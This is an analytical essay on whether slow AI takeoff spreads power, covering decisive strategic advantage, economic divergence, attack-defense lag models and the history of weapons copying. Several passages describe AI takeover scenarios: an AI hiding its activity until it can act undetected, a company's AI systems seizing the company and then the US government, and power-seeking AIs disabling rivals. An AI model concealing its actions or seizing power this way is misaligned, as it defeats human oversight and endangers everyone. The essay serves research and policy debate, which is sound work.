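# Does slower diffusion of powerful AI produce a multipolar world?

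## The claim that gradual progress spreads power

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers have long argued over how long a takeoff would last and who would hold power at the end of it. Many people expect that in a gradual takeoff, where AI capability rises continuously over years rather than jumping within days or months, rivals would keep up with the leader and nobody would dominate.

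A world is unipolar if one actor can overpower all the others, bipolar if two can defend themselves against any other, and multipolar if several can. Writers on AI often use a looser test. *Multipolar Scenarios* (Raemon and Dakara, 2024), a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a scenario multipolar if no single AI or agent takes over the world. A world in which one actor could take over but chooses not to is multipolar by this test but unipolar by the stricter one, because everyone else depends on that actor's restraint.

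### The original dispute

The terms of this dispute come from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with that advantage could, but need not, form a "singleton", a single agency that makes the decisions at the global level.

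Bostrom compares how long the takeoff lasts with how far the runner-up trails the frontrunner. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, reports that he found historical gaps of a few months to a few years between leading technology projects and their followers. With a six-month gap, the first project would finish a week-long takeoff before the second began, but the two would overlap for nearly all of a thirty-year takeoff. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a faster one, and expected that one project would probably end up alone in the lead unless there was extensive collaboration beforehand.

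The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, replied in July 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that a project starting with a tiny share of the world's resources can take over only if it grows faster than the rest of the world, which requires it to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and he could not see how it would. In his view, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of good software modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Software that helps to write better software would speed up outsiders nearly as much as the project itself. And a project that hides its work to stop others building on it also gives up the revenue it needs to grow. Hanson compared Bostrom's frontrunner to a medieval blacksmith who forges an "industry" by himself, when real industry is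 spread across thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions.

Hanson later added theft to his argument. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he writes that the small team has to beat the whole world at some mixture of innovating and stealing, while the rest of the world is also innovating, stealing and guarding against thieves. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, an admiring review of Bostrom's book, cited Hanson's objection as one of the reasons to consider the matter unsettled.

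Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in a guest note in Grace's guide. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. A small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the tool is good enough to make up for the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world. A thousandfold rise would make the team equivalent to a trillion dollars of effort, which he noted would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a jump large enough to outcompete the world was conceivable but unlikely.

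Christiano nevertheless agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how AI will progress, and less about what would follow from a sudden leap.

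### The claim at its strongest

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) contains the fullest short statement of the gradualist position, although Kokotajlo wrote it to dispute that position. He paraphrased what he had heard from supporters and reported Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo argued that at such speeds a short lead might be enough for domination. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he acknowledged a flaw in one of his key arguments and offered an improved version. There are four reasons for the gradualist position.

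Sudden jumps in technology are rare, so there will always be another project only slightly less powerful than the best. Beren (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a self-improving AI can pull far ahead of its rivals only if it doubles its capability in much less time than they need to catch up. He says training a successor model currently takes three to six months, so the leader in a close race would not get many rounds of improvement before the others caught up.

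Trade could also spread power. A technology earns more the more widely its owner deploys it, so the owner usually sells or leases it. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might reasonably have expected it to speed up all further invention but would still have been foolish to hoard it and try to seize power alone. If an AI company sells versions of its system to many organizations, the system may do most of the world's work while acting for many different customers.

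If the leader won't sell its technology, others may get it through leaks and spying. If that also fails, they can pool their own technology and withhold it from the leader. Christiano put this last point more bluntly in the discussion under Grace's guide, arguing that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing everyone else's.

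Yudkowsky disputed the premise that smooth progress in a technology brings smooth progress in what it can do in the world. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will already have transformed the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would come first, but not that its effects would be nearly as large. He pointed out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not just slightly slower aircraft. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. If Yudkowsky is right, rivals might be only one modest technical step behind the leader and still fall short of a critical threshold in what their AI can do.

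### Three things that "slow" can mean

People who expect a slow takeoff to spread power rarely say what would be slow. Suppose one of several bakeries on a street makes the best bread. Progress at the frontier, meaning the best existing technology and the people who have it, is slow if that bakery's recipe improves a little at a time. Spread to rivals is slow if the other bakers need years to work out how the bread is made. Adoption is slow if they have the recipe but keep baking the old loaf because the new one needs different ovens and a night shift.

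Among competing bakeries, slow progress at the frontier helps those behind, because they have less to catch up with. Slow spread of improvements to rivals helps the leader. Suppose the best bakery makes one improvement a year. If the others copy each improvement within six months, they are never more than one behind. If copying takes five years, they stay five behind, however gradual each improvement was. Slow adoption can help either side, depending on who is slow. A leader that rarely bakes its new loaf gains little from inventing it, and rivals that have the recipe but don't use it lose customers to the leader.

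"Diffusion" can mean either the spread of a technology to others or its passage into wide use. Slower diffusion to rivals prolongs a lead, so the gradualist claim depends on slow progress at the frontier and comparatively quick diffusion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that a slow takeoff seems more likely to produce a highly multipolar world, because commercial developers would license out copies of their systems and competitors would have time to bring alternatives up to speed. In both cases, the technology spreads faster than the frontier moves.

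Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a test that he and Yudkowsky discuss. Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy in 2014 at fifteen years, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be the fastest growth in history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a passage in which Hanson expected the next great economic transition to last roughly a decade. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson modeled a gradual takeoff and predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

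Bostrom classed takeoffs lasting minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. Many people now call a four-year takeoff slow, but it is moderate on his scale. He thought a moderate takeoff could lead to either a multipolar world or a single dominant power, so his view doesn't clearly support the claim that a four-year takeoff would spread power.

### Whose power counts

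Polarity also depends on which actors one counts. They may be states, as in most writing on war and diplomacy, or companies, or the few people who control a company or a government. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on AI safety, they are the AI systems themselves. The same world can be multipolar by one count and not by another. Three states with matching AI systems make a multipolar world of states, but a handful of officials or executives could be taking control within each one. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, name the undermining of liberal democracy as one of three critical risks of a race between states to build superintelligence, along with war between great powers and loss of control over the systems. The risk to democracy remains even if the race leaves the states evenly matched.

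A multipolar world can still have only a few powers. Christiano expected wartime coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. Beren distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few systems compete, from a fully diluted world with an enormous number of them. For anyone outside the oligopoly, that difference matters more than the difference between an oligopoly and a single ruler. Kokotajlo observes that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. They kept one another in check but carved up most of the rest of the world between them, so most people in that multipolar world were shut out of power.

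Any conclusion about whether the world will be multipolar also needs to specify when. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, points out that a multipolar world may persist or may eventually produce a singleton, so a close race in the early years of a takeoff does not settle how the takeoff ends.

### What the inference requires

Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff would probably produce a dominant power, but this does not imply that a gradual one would not. Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a very fast takeoff would be sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage rapidly. The gradualist claim therefore needs its own support, and the inference from gradual progress to a multipolar world has five steps. If any step fails, the inference fails, although the world might still turn out multipolar for another reason.

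1. **The lead stays small.** The frontrunner's margin must remain too narrow to win with for as long as the takeoff lasts. A margin of a few months can hide a large difference in ability. As Grace summarizes Bostrom, if progress accelerates, a project that started just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

2. **Rivals can copy the technology.** They need the designs or the means to work them out, the people who know how to make them run, and the chips and data centers. Bostrom doubted that copying always gets easier as the gap widens, since a follower who drops far enough back may be unable to use what the leader is doing.

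3. **Rivals can adopt it.** Armies, ministries and companies have to pay for the new technology and then reorganize around it, which can take longer than obtaining it.

4. **Adoption turns into power.** An actor might use AI everywhere and gain little that matters in a conflict. The reverse is possible too: Sotala suggests that where attack is easier than defense, a relatively small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might be enough.

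5. **The leader cannot use its time to lock in its position.** Even a temporary lead gives its holder a chance to sabotage rival projects, to get them banned, or to buy up the talent and computing power they depend on. Beren doubts that the political and economic routes would work in a race measured in months, because elections come years apart and a fortune large enough to corner the market takes time to build. If rivals need years to catch up, the leader has that time.

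## How a leader's advantage changes as progress speeds up

Whether a lead stays small depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. The lead in time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The lead in capability is how much more the leader can do, or knows, at the same moment. When progress speeds up, the lead in time can shrink while the lead in capability grows. Much of the disagreement about gradual takeoffs comes from switching between the two measures.

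### Hoarded ideas and shared ideas

Kokotajlo made this mistake in his 2019 argument that a gradual takeoff could still produce a dominant power, and he noticed it himself a few months later. He began with military history, rating states' ability to wage war with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about nine games in ten. By his estimate, the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade. Kokotajlo concluded that a great power of the industrial era could have conquered the world if it had ever got 30 years ahead of everyone else.

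Those ratings are guesses, and he said he was no historian. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, yet the US-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. But Iraq fought almost alone, so the war is weak evidence of how a leader would fare against everyone else at once.

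If technology advanced ten times faster than in the industrial era, three years would bring 30 years' worth of progress. At a hundred times the speed, the same progress would take about four months. Kokotajlo therefore put the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage at 0.3 to 3 years. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) applies a tenfold speedup to research on undersea sensing. If AI brought that speedup from 2030, the field would advance by a century before 2040. When the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines entered service, science would already be fifty years past the level expected for the end of the submarine's working life. A navy two years behind in that field would be 20 years behind at the earlier pace of research.

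Kokotajlo also answered the objection that one project could get that far ahead only by inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He imagined projects that each discover ideas at their own rate and either publish or hoard them. Every project can use its own hoard plus everything public, so the project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more. He expected hoarding to be feasible because leaks and spying would not speed up along with the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a project could survive without selling its ideas early, since investors and parent companies already funded AI labs through years of losses. He put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff at 30% or more.

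Kokotajlo thought a coalition of rivals would find it harder to pool research and shut the leader out than to run a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few gifted people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as a single project with a decisive strategic advantage. That reply preserves the claim that one project could gain such an advantage but weakens it, because a coalition of most of the world's states is very different from the lone frontrunner that people worry about.

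His illustration also overstates the lead, though this is a smaller problem. He pictured a leading project that starts a year ahead, slips to six months ahead midway through the takeoff, and still has a lead equal to 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the industrial-era pace, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

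Kokotajlo's serious mistake, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 100 ideas a year, it will need three years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up and the follower gains 1,000 a year, it will need only 0.3 years.

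How the leader's advantage changes depends heavily on where the ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the follower reaches each point a fixed time after the leader, like the second of two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The result is different if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries that everyone can use, which Kokotajlo compared to a strong wind pushing both cars. In the example, the leader might gain 1,000 ideas a year and the follower 990, of which they share 900. After a year the gap has grown from 300 ideas to 310, but the follower could now reach the leader's current total in less than four months.

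The correction removes most of the leader's expected benefit from speed. At the old pace of 100 ideas a year, a leader that needs a 30-year lead must be 3,000 ideas ahead, so a lead of 300 ideas is a tenth of what it needs. At ten times the pace, the leader needs to be only three years ahead, but at 1,000 ideas a year that is still 3,000 ideas, so 300 is still a tenth. Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. When a commenter suggested that the essay's main claim survived, he answered that its core argument now pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, at least where many projects contribute to progress.

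He still defended his premises that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough in a gradual takeoff and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology today. But he gave up the expectation that a lead would easily last. When pressed on whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he said "maybe" and called his model a bit janky. He still thought a decisive strategic advantage was probably more likely in this transition than in earlier ones, since leaks might not keep pace with the technology.

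Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government rather than fighting it, using lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, and perhaps "some skullduggery". He thought this would probably happen after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would have enough of a lead.

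### An economy that outgrows the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country with an economy eight times the size of another's stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to create more labor, which would produce more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

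He illustrates the argument with a formula for the size of an economy after t years:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. The formula assumes that an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Take k = 0.01 and two economies that start at sizes 2 and 1, growing at 2% and 1% a year. After 40 years the larger has reached 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 and the smaller 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6. The larger economy's lead in time is still 50 years. At the start, the smaller economy needed 50 years to reach size 2, and in year 40 it needs another 50 years to reach size 10.

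In year 50 the smaller economy reaches size 2 and the formula makes the larger one infinite, which would not happen in a real economy. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studied equations of this kind as models of AI that improves AI. He showed that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the "generation time", the time for one cycle of the feedback loop, shrinks toward zero. He expects growth to stop being faster than exponential once nobody can shorten the loop any further. He also described growth paths that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in finite time.

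These limits make the divergence less extreme but don't reverse it. The ratio between leader and follower still rises as long as larger economies grow faster or better AI systems improve faster. Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If each generation of AI is 1.5 times as capable as the one before, a leader six months ahead is 2.25 times as capable as its rival when a generation takes three months, and about 11 times as capable when it takes one month.

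Davidson gives an example with less extreme results than his formula. If one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead, but that lead now amounts to seven doublings. Its economy is 128 times as large as the other's and makes up more than 99% of the two combined.

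*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI does the research on AI, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that this could quickly open a large gap but finds it unclear whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage, because rivals could steal its models or attack its projects. The gap is bound to grow only if each side's progress depends on its own resources. Davidson addressed four objections to his argument, most of which challenge that assumption.

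Countries that trade with one another grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the countries producing the other three-quarters trade among themselves, they would outgrow it as the larger economy. In the formula, with k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 3 and 1, the bloc's share of total output rises from 75% to about 95% in 30 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half, since a rise like the eightfold one he reports in Britain's share of world output between 1500 and 1900 would take it to about 72%. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

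**Self-sufficiency.** No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might reduce everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share and could then start outgrowing the others. It might also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to leave to get favorable terms. If output were doubling every few weeks, the lost growth would seem minor.

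This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone loses the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world lost only one-third, the leader's share would fall to about 43%, below the threshold.

Davidson found copying the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. When companies sell access to a model, others can train on its outputs, and buyers can take chips and robots apart. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to block many profitable sales that its own companies would be competing to make.

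He also expects AI to be most valuable where it can direct workers and factories, and most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Much of the new physical technology would start out abroad, so a government trying to contain it would be too late.

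If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of a bloc might foresee this and refuse to set the precedent. Davidson thought that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this might happen if a US-led bloc extended its restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to control the economy. He is unsure whether a country that trades normally would keep its lead.

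Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this underrated the leader, because spying, leaking and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If one country's AI systems were making progress 100 times faster than normal, human engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to work out how its products were made, and by then they would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop, because AI systems rather than human employees would hold the secrets. He thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it entered the explosion years, or perhaps only months, ahead of everyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

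Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. If AI speeds up designing a technology from scratch, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if both sides had similar AI, but not if the copier's AI were six months older and progress were very fast. Davidson partly conceded the point. He estimated that in such a scenario, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly, and that copying could then be too slow.

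Davidson and Kokotajlo continued to disagree mostly about how fast the physical economy would grow. Davidson thought that once software stopped improving, other countries would get AI nearly as good as the leader's with years of factory building still to come. A company such as ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the runner-up's offer. Kokotajlo expected industry to expand while the AI was still improving, so that the leader would hold more than half of useful physical capital before anyone caught up. He also expected the leader to use its months of superiority to slow rivals down. Neither had much evidence about how quickly robots could build more robots.

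In an example from Davidson's appendix, a company with a monopoly on the best AI might acquire $1 trillion of physical capital and have nine months before a rival caught up. To overtake the rest of the world, which holds roughly $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year when AGI first arrives. Davidson later decided to start the count after a further period of rapid software progress, which made the scenario more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it.

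A lead in output might also be temporary. If technology eventually reaches a limit, the leader stops growing and the others catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could use its years of superiority to claim resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of those resources would make its share permanent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that wealth does not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed state. The US economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet it cannot dictate to either country. Davidson acknowledged that he had left this out but suggested that a large enough economic lead would eventually produce the technology to disarm such states.

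### Attack, lag and defense

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, leaves out growth and considers only which of two power-seeking AI systems would be ready sooner. The first tries to disable the second as soon as it can, and the second tries to protect itself as soon as it can. In this model, "takeoff" means the period from when a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defense.

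The model has four durations: the takeoff time T, the lag L between the start of one system's takeoff and the start of the other's, the attack time A, and the defense time D. Counting from the start of the first takeoff, the leader can complete an attack at T + A and the follower can complete a defense at L + T + D. The leader prevails if

T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides and cancels, leaving A < L + D. In this model, a ten-year takeoff and a ten-day takeoff have the same outcome if A, L and D are the same.

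In one numerical case, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack time 6 and the defense time 3, each varying a little around its average. The leader's attack is ready after about 6 units and the follower's defense after about 63, so the leader is almost certain to win. In the other case, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defense time 3. The defense is then ready after about 18 units, before the attack at about 30, and the leader's chance of winning is about 3 in 1,000.

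These cases show that whether a lag is dangerous depends on how long attack and defense take. The longest lag a follower can survive is the attack time minus the defense time. If defending takes longer than attacking, the follower loses even if it starts almost when the leader does. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally thought it fairly likely that defense would take longer, at least in cyberwar with small budgets. If attacker and defender can each afford to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker gets in. With much larger budgets, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws.

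Takeoff time cancels out only under several assumptions, some of which are doubtful for a gradual takeoff. The model assumes, for example, that both systems have the same takeoff time. If one project is faster, it gains more time over the other in a longer takeoff. A follower that starts six months late but needs 10% less time, because its makers can copy the leader, gains about five weeks in a one-year takeoff, which is not enough to catch up. In a ten-year takeoff it gains a full year and finishes six months before the original leader. If the follower instead needs 10% more time, perhaps because its makers take more care over safety, it falls a further year behind in a ten-year takeoff.

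In the model, the follower also cannot begin its defense until its own takeoff is over. A gradualist should object to this assumption most, because states and companies can repair software and harden their networks long before they have an AI as good as the leader's. Suppose the lag is 60 days, the attack time is 6 days, and a defense that takes 200 days can begin at the start of the follower's takeoff. The defense is then complete on day 260. If takeoff lasts 30 days, the leader strikes on day 36 and wins. If it lasts three years, the leader cannot strike until about day 1,100, more than two years after the defense is complete. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves recommend giving defense a head start, for instance with automatic tools that find and fix weaknesses.

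The lag is also unlikely to stay the same when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's correction implies it would shrink if the projects draw mostly on shared ideas. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the lag could be long if capability comes in unpredictable jumps, and that it shortens as more projects enter the race.

In the model, a completed defense works perfectly however strong the attacker is, so the model doesn't account for Bostrom's point that a project close behind the leader can be far less capable by the end of an accelerating takeoff. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI mostly improves itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Kirk-Giannini and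 Goldstein disagreed that this would affect the outcome, but acknowledged that it could if an attack's success depended on relative capability.

If each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, the leader in Davidson's two-economy example starts with a 67% chance, when the sizes are 2 and 1. After 40 years, the sizes are 10 and 1.67, and its chance is 86%. If both sides grew exponentially at the same rate, its chance would stay at 67% however fast they grew. But if victory depended on the absolute difference in strength, the leader's advantage would grow even at equal growth rates.

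More competitors make domination harder, because the leader has to divide its resources among the attacks and beat each competitor before that competitor's defense is ready. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend. The draft leaves out bargaining, on the grounds that neither side could trust the other to keep an agreement. If both sides had a lot to gain from trade, the leader might prefer a deal.

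### Speed and the size of the lead

A leader's advantage in capability depends on both its lead in time and the speed of progress, so speed alone does not decide whether power spreads. Dividing the lead by the time capability takes to double gives the number of doublings the leader is ahead. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier AI. That lead would make them 2 to 4 times as capable if capability doubled every year, and 16 to 256 times as capable if it doubled every three months.

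A faster frontier therefore helps the leader if its lead in time holds. Whether it holds depends on how much the follower gains from the leader's discoveries and from the common stock:

| How the two sides progress | Lead in time | Lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared ideas, pace rises tenfold | Falls from 3 years to about 0.3 | Stays near 300 ideas |
| Separate economies, both growing 2% a year | Stays at 35 years | Ratio stays at 2 |
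| Separate economies, larger one grows faster | Stays at 50 years | Ratio rises from 2 to 6 in 40 years |

The gradualist claim corresponds to the first row. It holds only if copying speeds up about as much as invention does, an assumption Davidson and Kokotajlo disputed. If invention becomes ten times faster and copying only twice as fast, the follower falls further behind in capability even though the leader's lead in time shrinks.

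Slow progress doesn't guarantee a multipolar world either. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wide use generates data that improve the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, some early leads faded because technology spread or investment was slow to adjust, and others compounded into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but not necessary. A shorter companion piece with the same title notes that China's ability to build and deploy on a large scale could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best models. Sytsma assumed that AI can fully replace human labor and that companies can deploy it reliably,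 so the simulations show what could happen under those conditions, not how likely it is.

The models differ on how large a lead has to be to win. Kokotajlo's threshold is about 30 years of industrial-era progress, Davidson's is half of world output, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's is the difference between attack time and defense time, which might be only days. A country with far less than half of world output could still win by the last test if its attack were quick and its rivals' defenses slow. More time helps rivals only if they use it to copy the leader or prepare defenses. Sytsma found that a follower benefits much more from acting while the gap is still small.

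## Copying a rival's weapons

Davidson and Kokotajlo had little evidence on whether copying can keep pace with invention. The history of weapons provides some, because rival states have copied each other's weapons for well over a century, using spies, purchases and captured wrecks.

### The advantage of coming second

The case for easy copying goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who proposed in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that backward countries often industrialize differently from the countries ahead of them, including in how fast their industry grows. A latecomer can buy or imitate machines that took the leaders decades to invent. Later writers call this the "advantage of backwardness". Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, observed that most sophisticated courses in political economy include the model.

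Scholars of international relations applied the idea to weapons. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) summarizes their arguments in order to dispute them. In that summary, a state that copies saves the money the leader spent on research and avoids the leader's mistakes, including projects that turn out to be technically impossible. It can spend the savings on improving the design, and may end up ahead. The theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that competition would make the major powers' weapons look much the same. Michael Horowitz, who studies how military innovations spread, wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy.

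Imperial Japan fits this pattern well. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-made warships. Japan bought foreign examples, tested them exhaustively and improved on them. By 1912–13 it was commissioning battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

More recent changes seemed to make copying easier still. Commercial research overtook military research as the main source of new technology, so a state can buy much of what it needs on the open market. Spies can also steal designs over computer networks. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, feared that such theft could lead to "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". China-US Focus applied the argument to China, which could save money by imitating American weapons and then build them faster and in larger numbers. It added that being behind gives a country an opportunity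 but no inherent advantage, since it may try to leap ahead and fail.

### Why complexity makes copying harder

Gilli and Gilli accept that weapons were once easy to copy, but argue that they have since become so complex that copying them is much harder, despite globalization and cyber espionage.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs of parts, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. In most pairs the two parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs where they do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

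The parts also have to be more exact. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that make them hard to detect by radar, and three screw heads protruding less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect. Mauro Gilli told the journalist Franz-Stefan Gady in an interview that impurities in a turbine blade can be fatal, and that a flawless component may corrode because of the metal next to it.

A country therefore needs a much deeper industrial base to use a foreign design than it once did. During the First World War, carmakers could build aircraft with the tools and skills they already had, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Military production now depends on specialized equipment and people. In the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but copying them required computer-controlled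 milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had. Shipyard workers take six to eight years to approach full productivity.

Finally, much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that experienced people and teams hold it and cannot fully write it down. Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, and his coauthors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see that one design will be easier to make than another but be unable to explain why. The team also learns which of its ideas failed, and a finished blueprint contains little of that.

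Recruiting a defector doesn't solve the problem either. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth fighter, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, and each of them knew only a small part of it. According to Gilli and Gilli, computer-aided design doesn't replace engineers' experience, because someone still has to choose among many possible designs and interpret ambiguous test results. They thought the AI of 2019 couldn't replace it either, but their argument is weaker if AI can now run the tests and learn from them.

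### Battleships and stealth fighters

The brothers tested the argument on two rising powers, Imperial Germany and modern China.

Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906. It carried only big guns, had the firepower of two or three older battleships, and was faster and better armored. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including those Germany had built over the previous decade.

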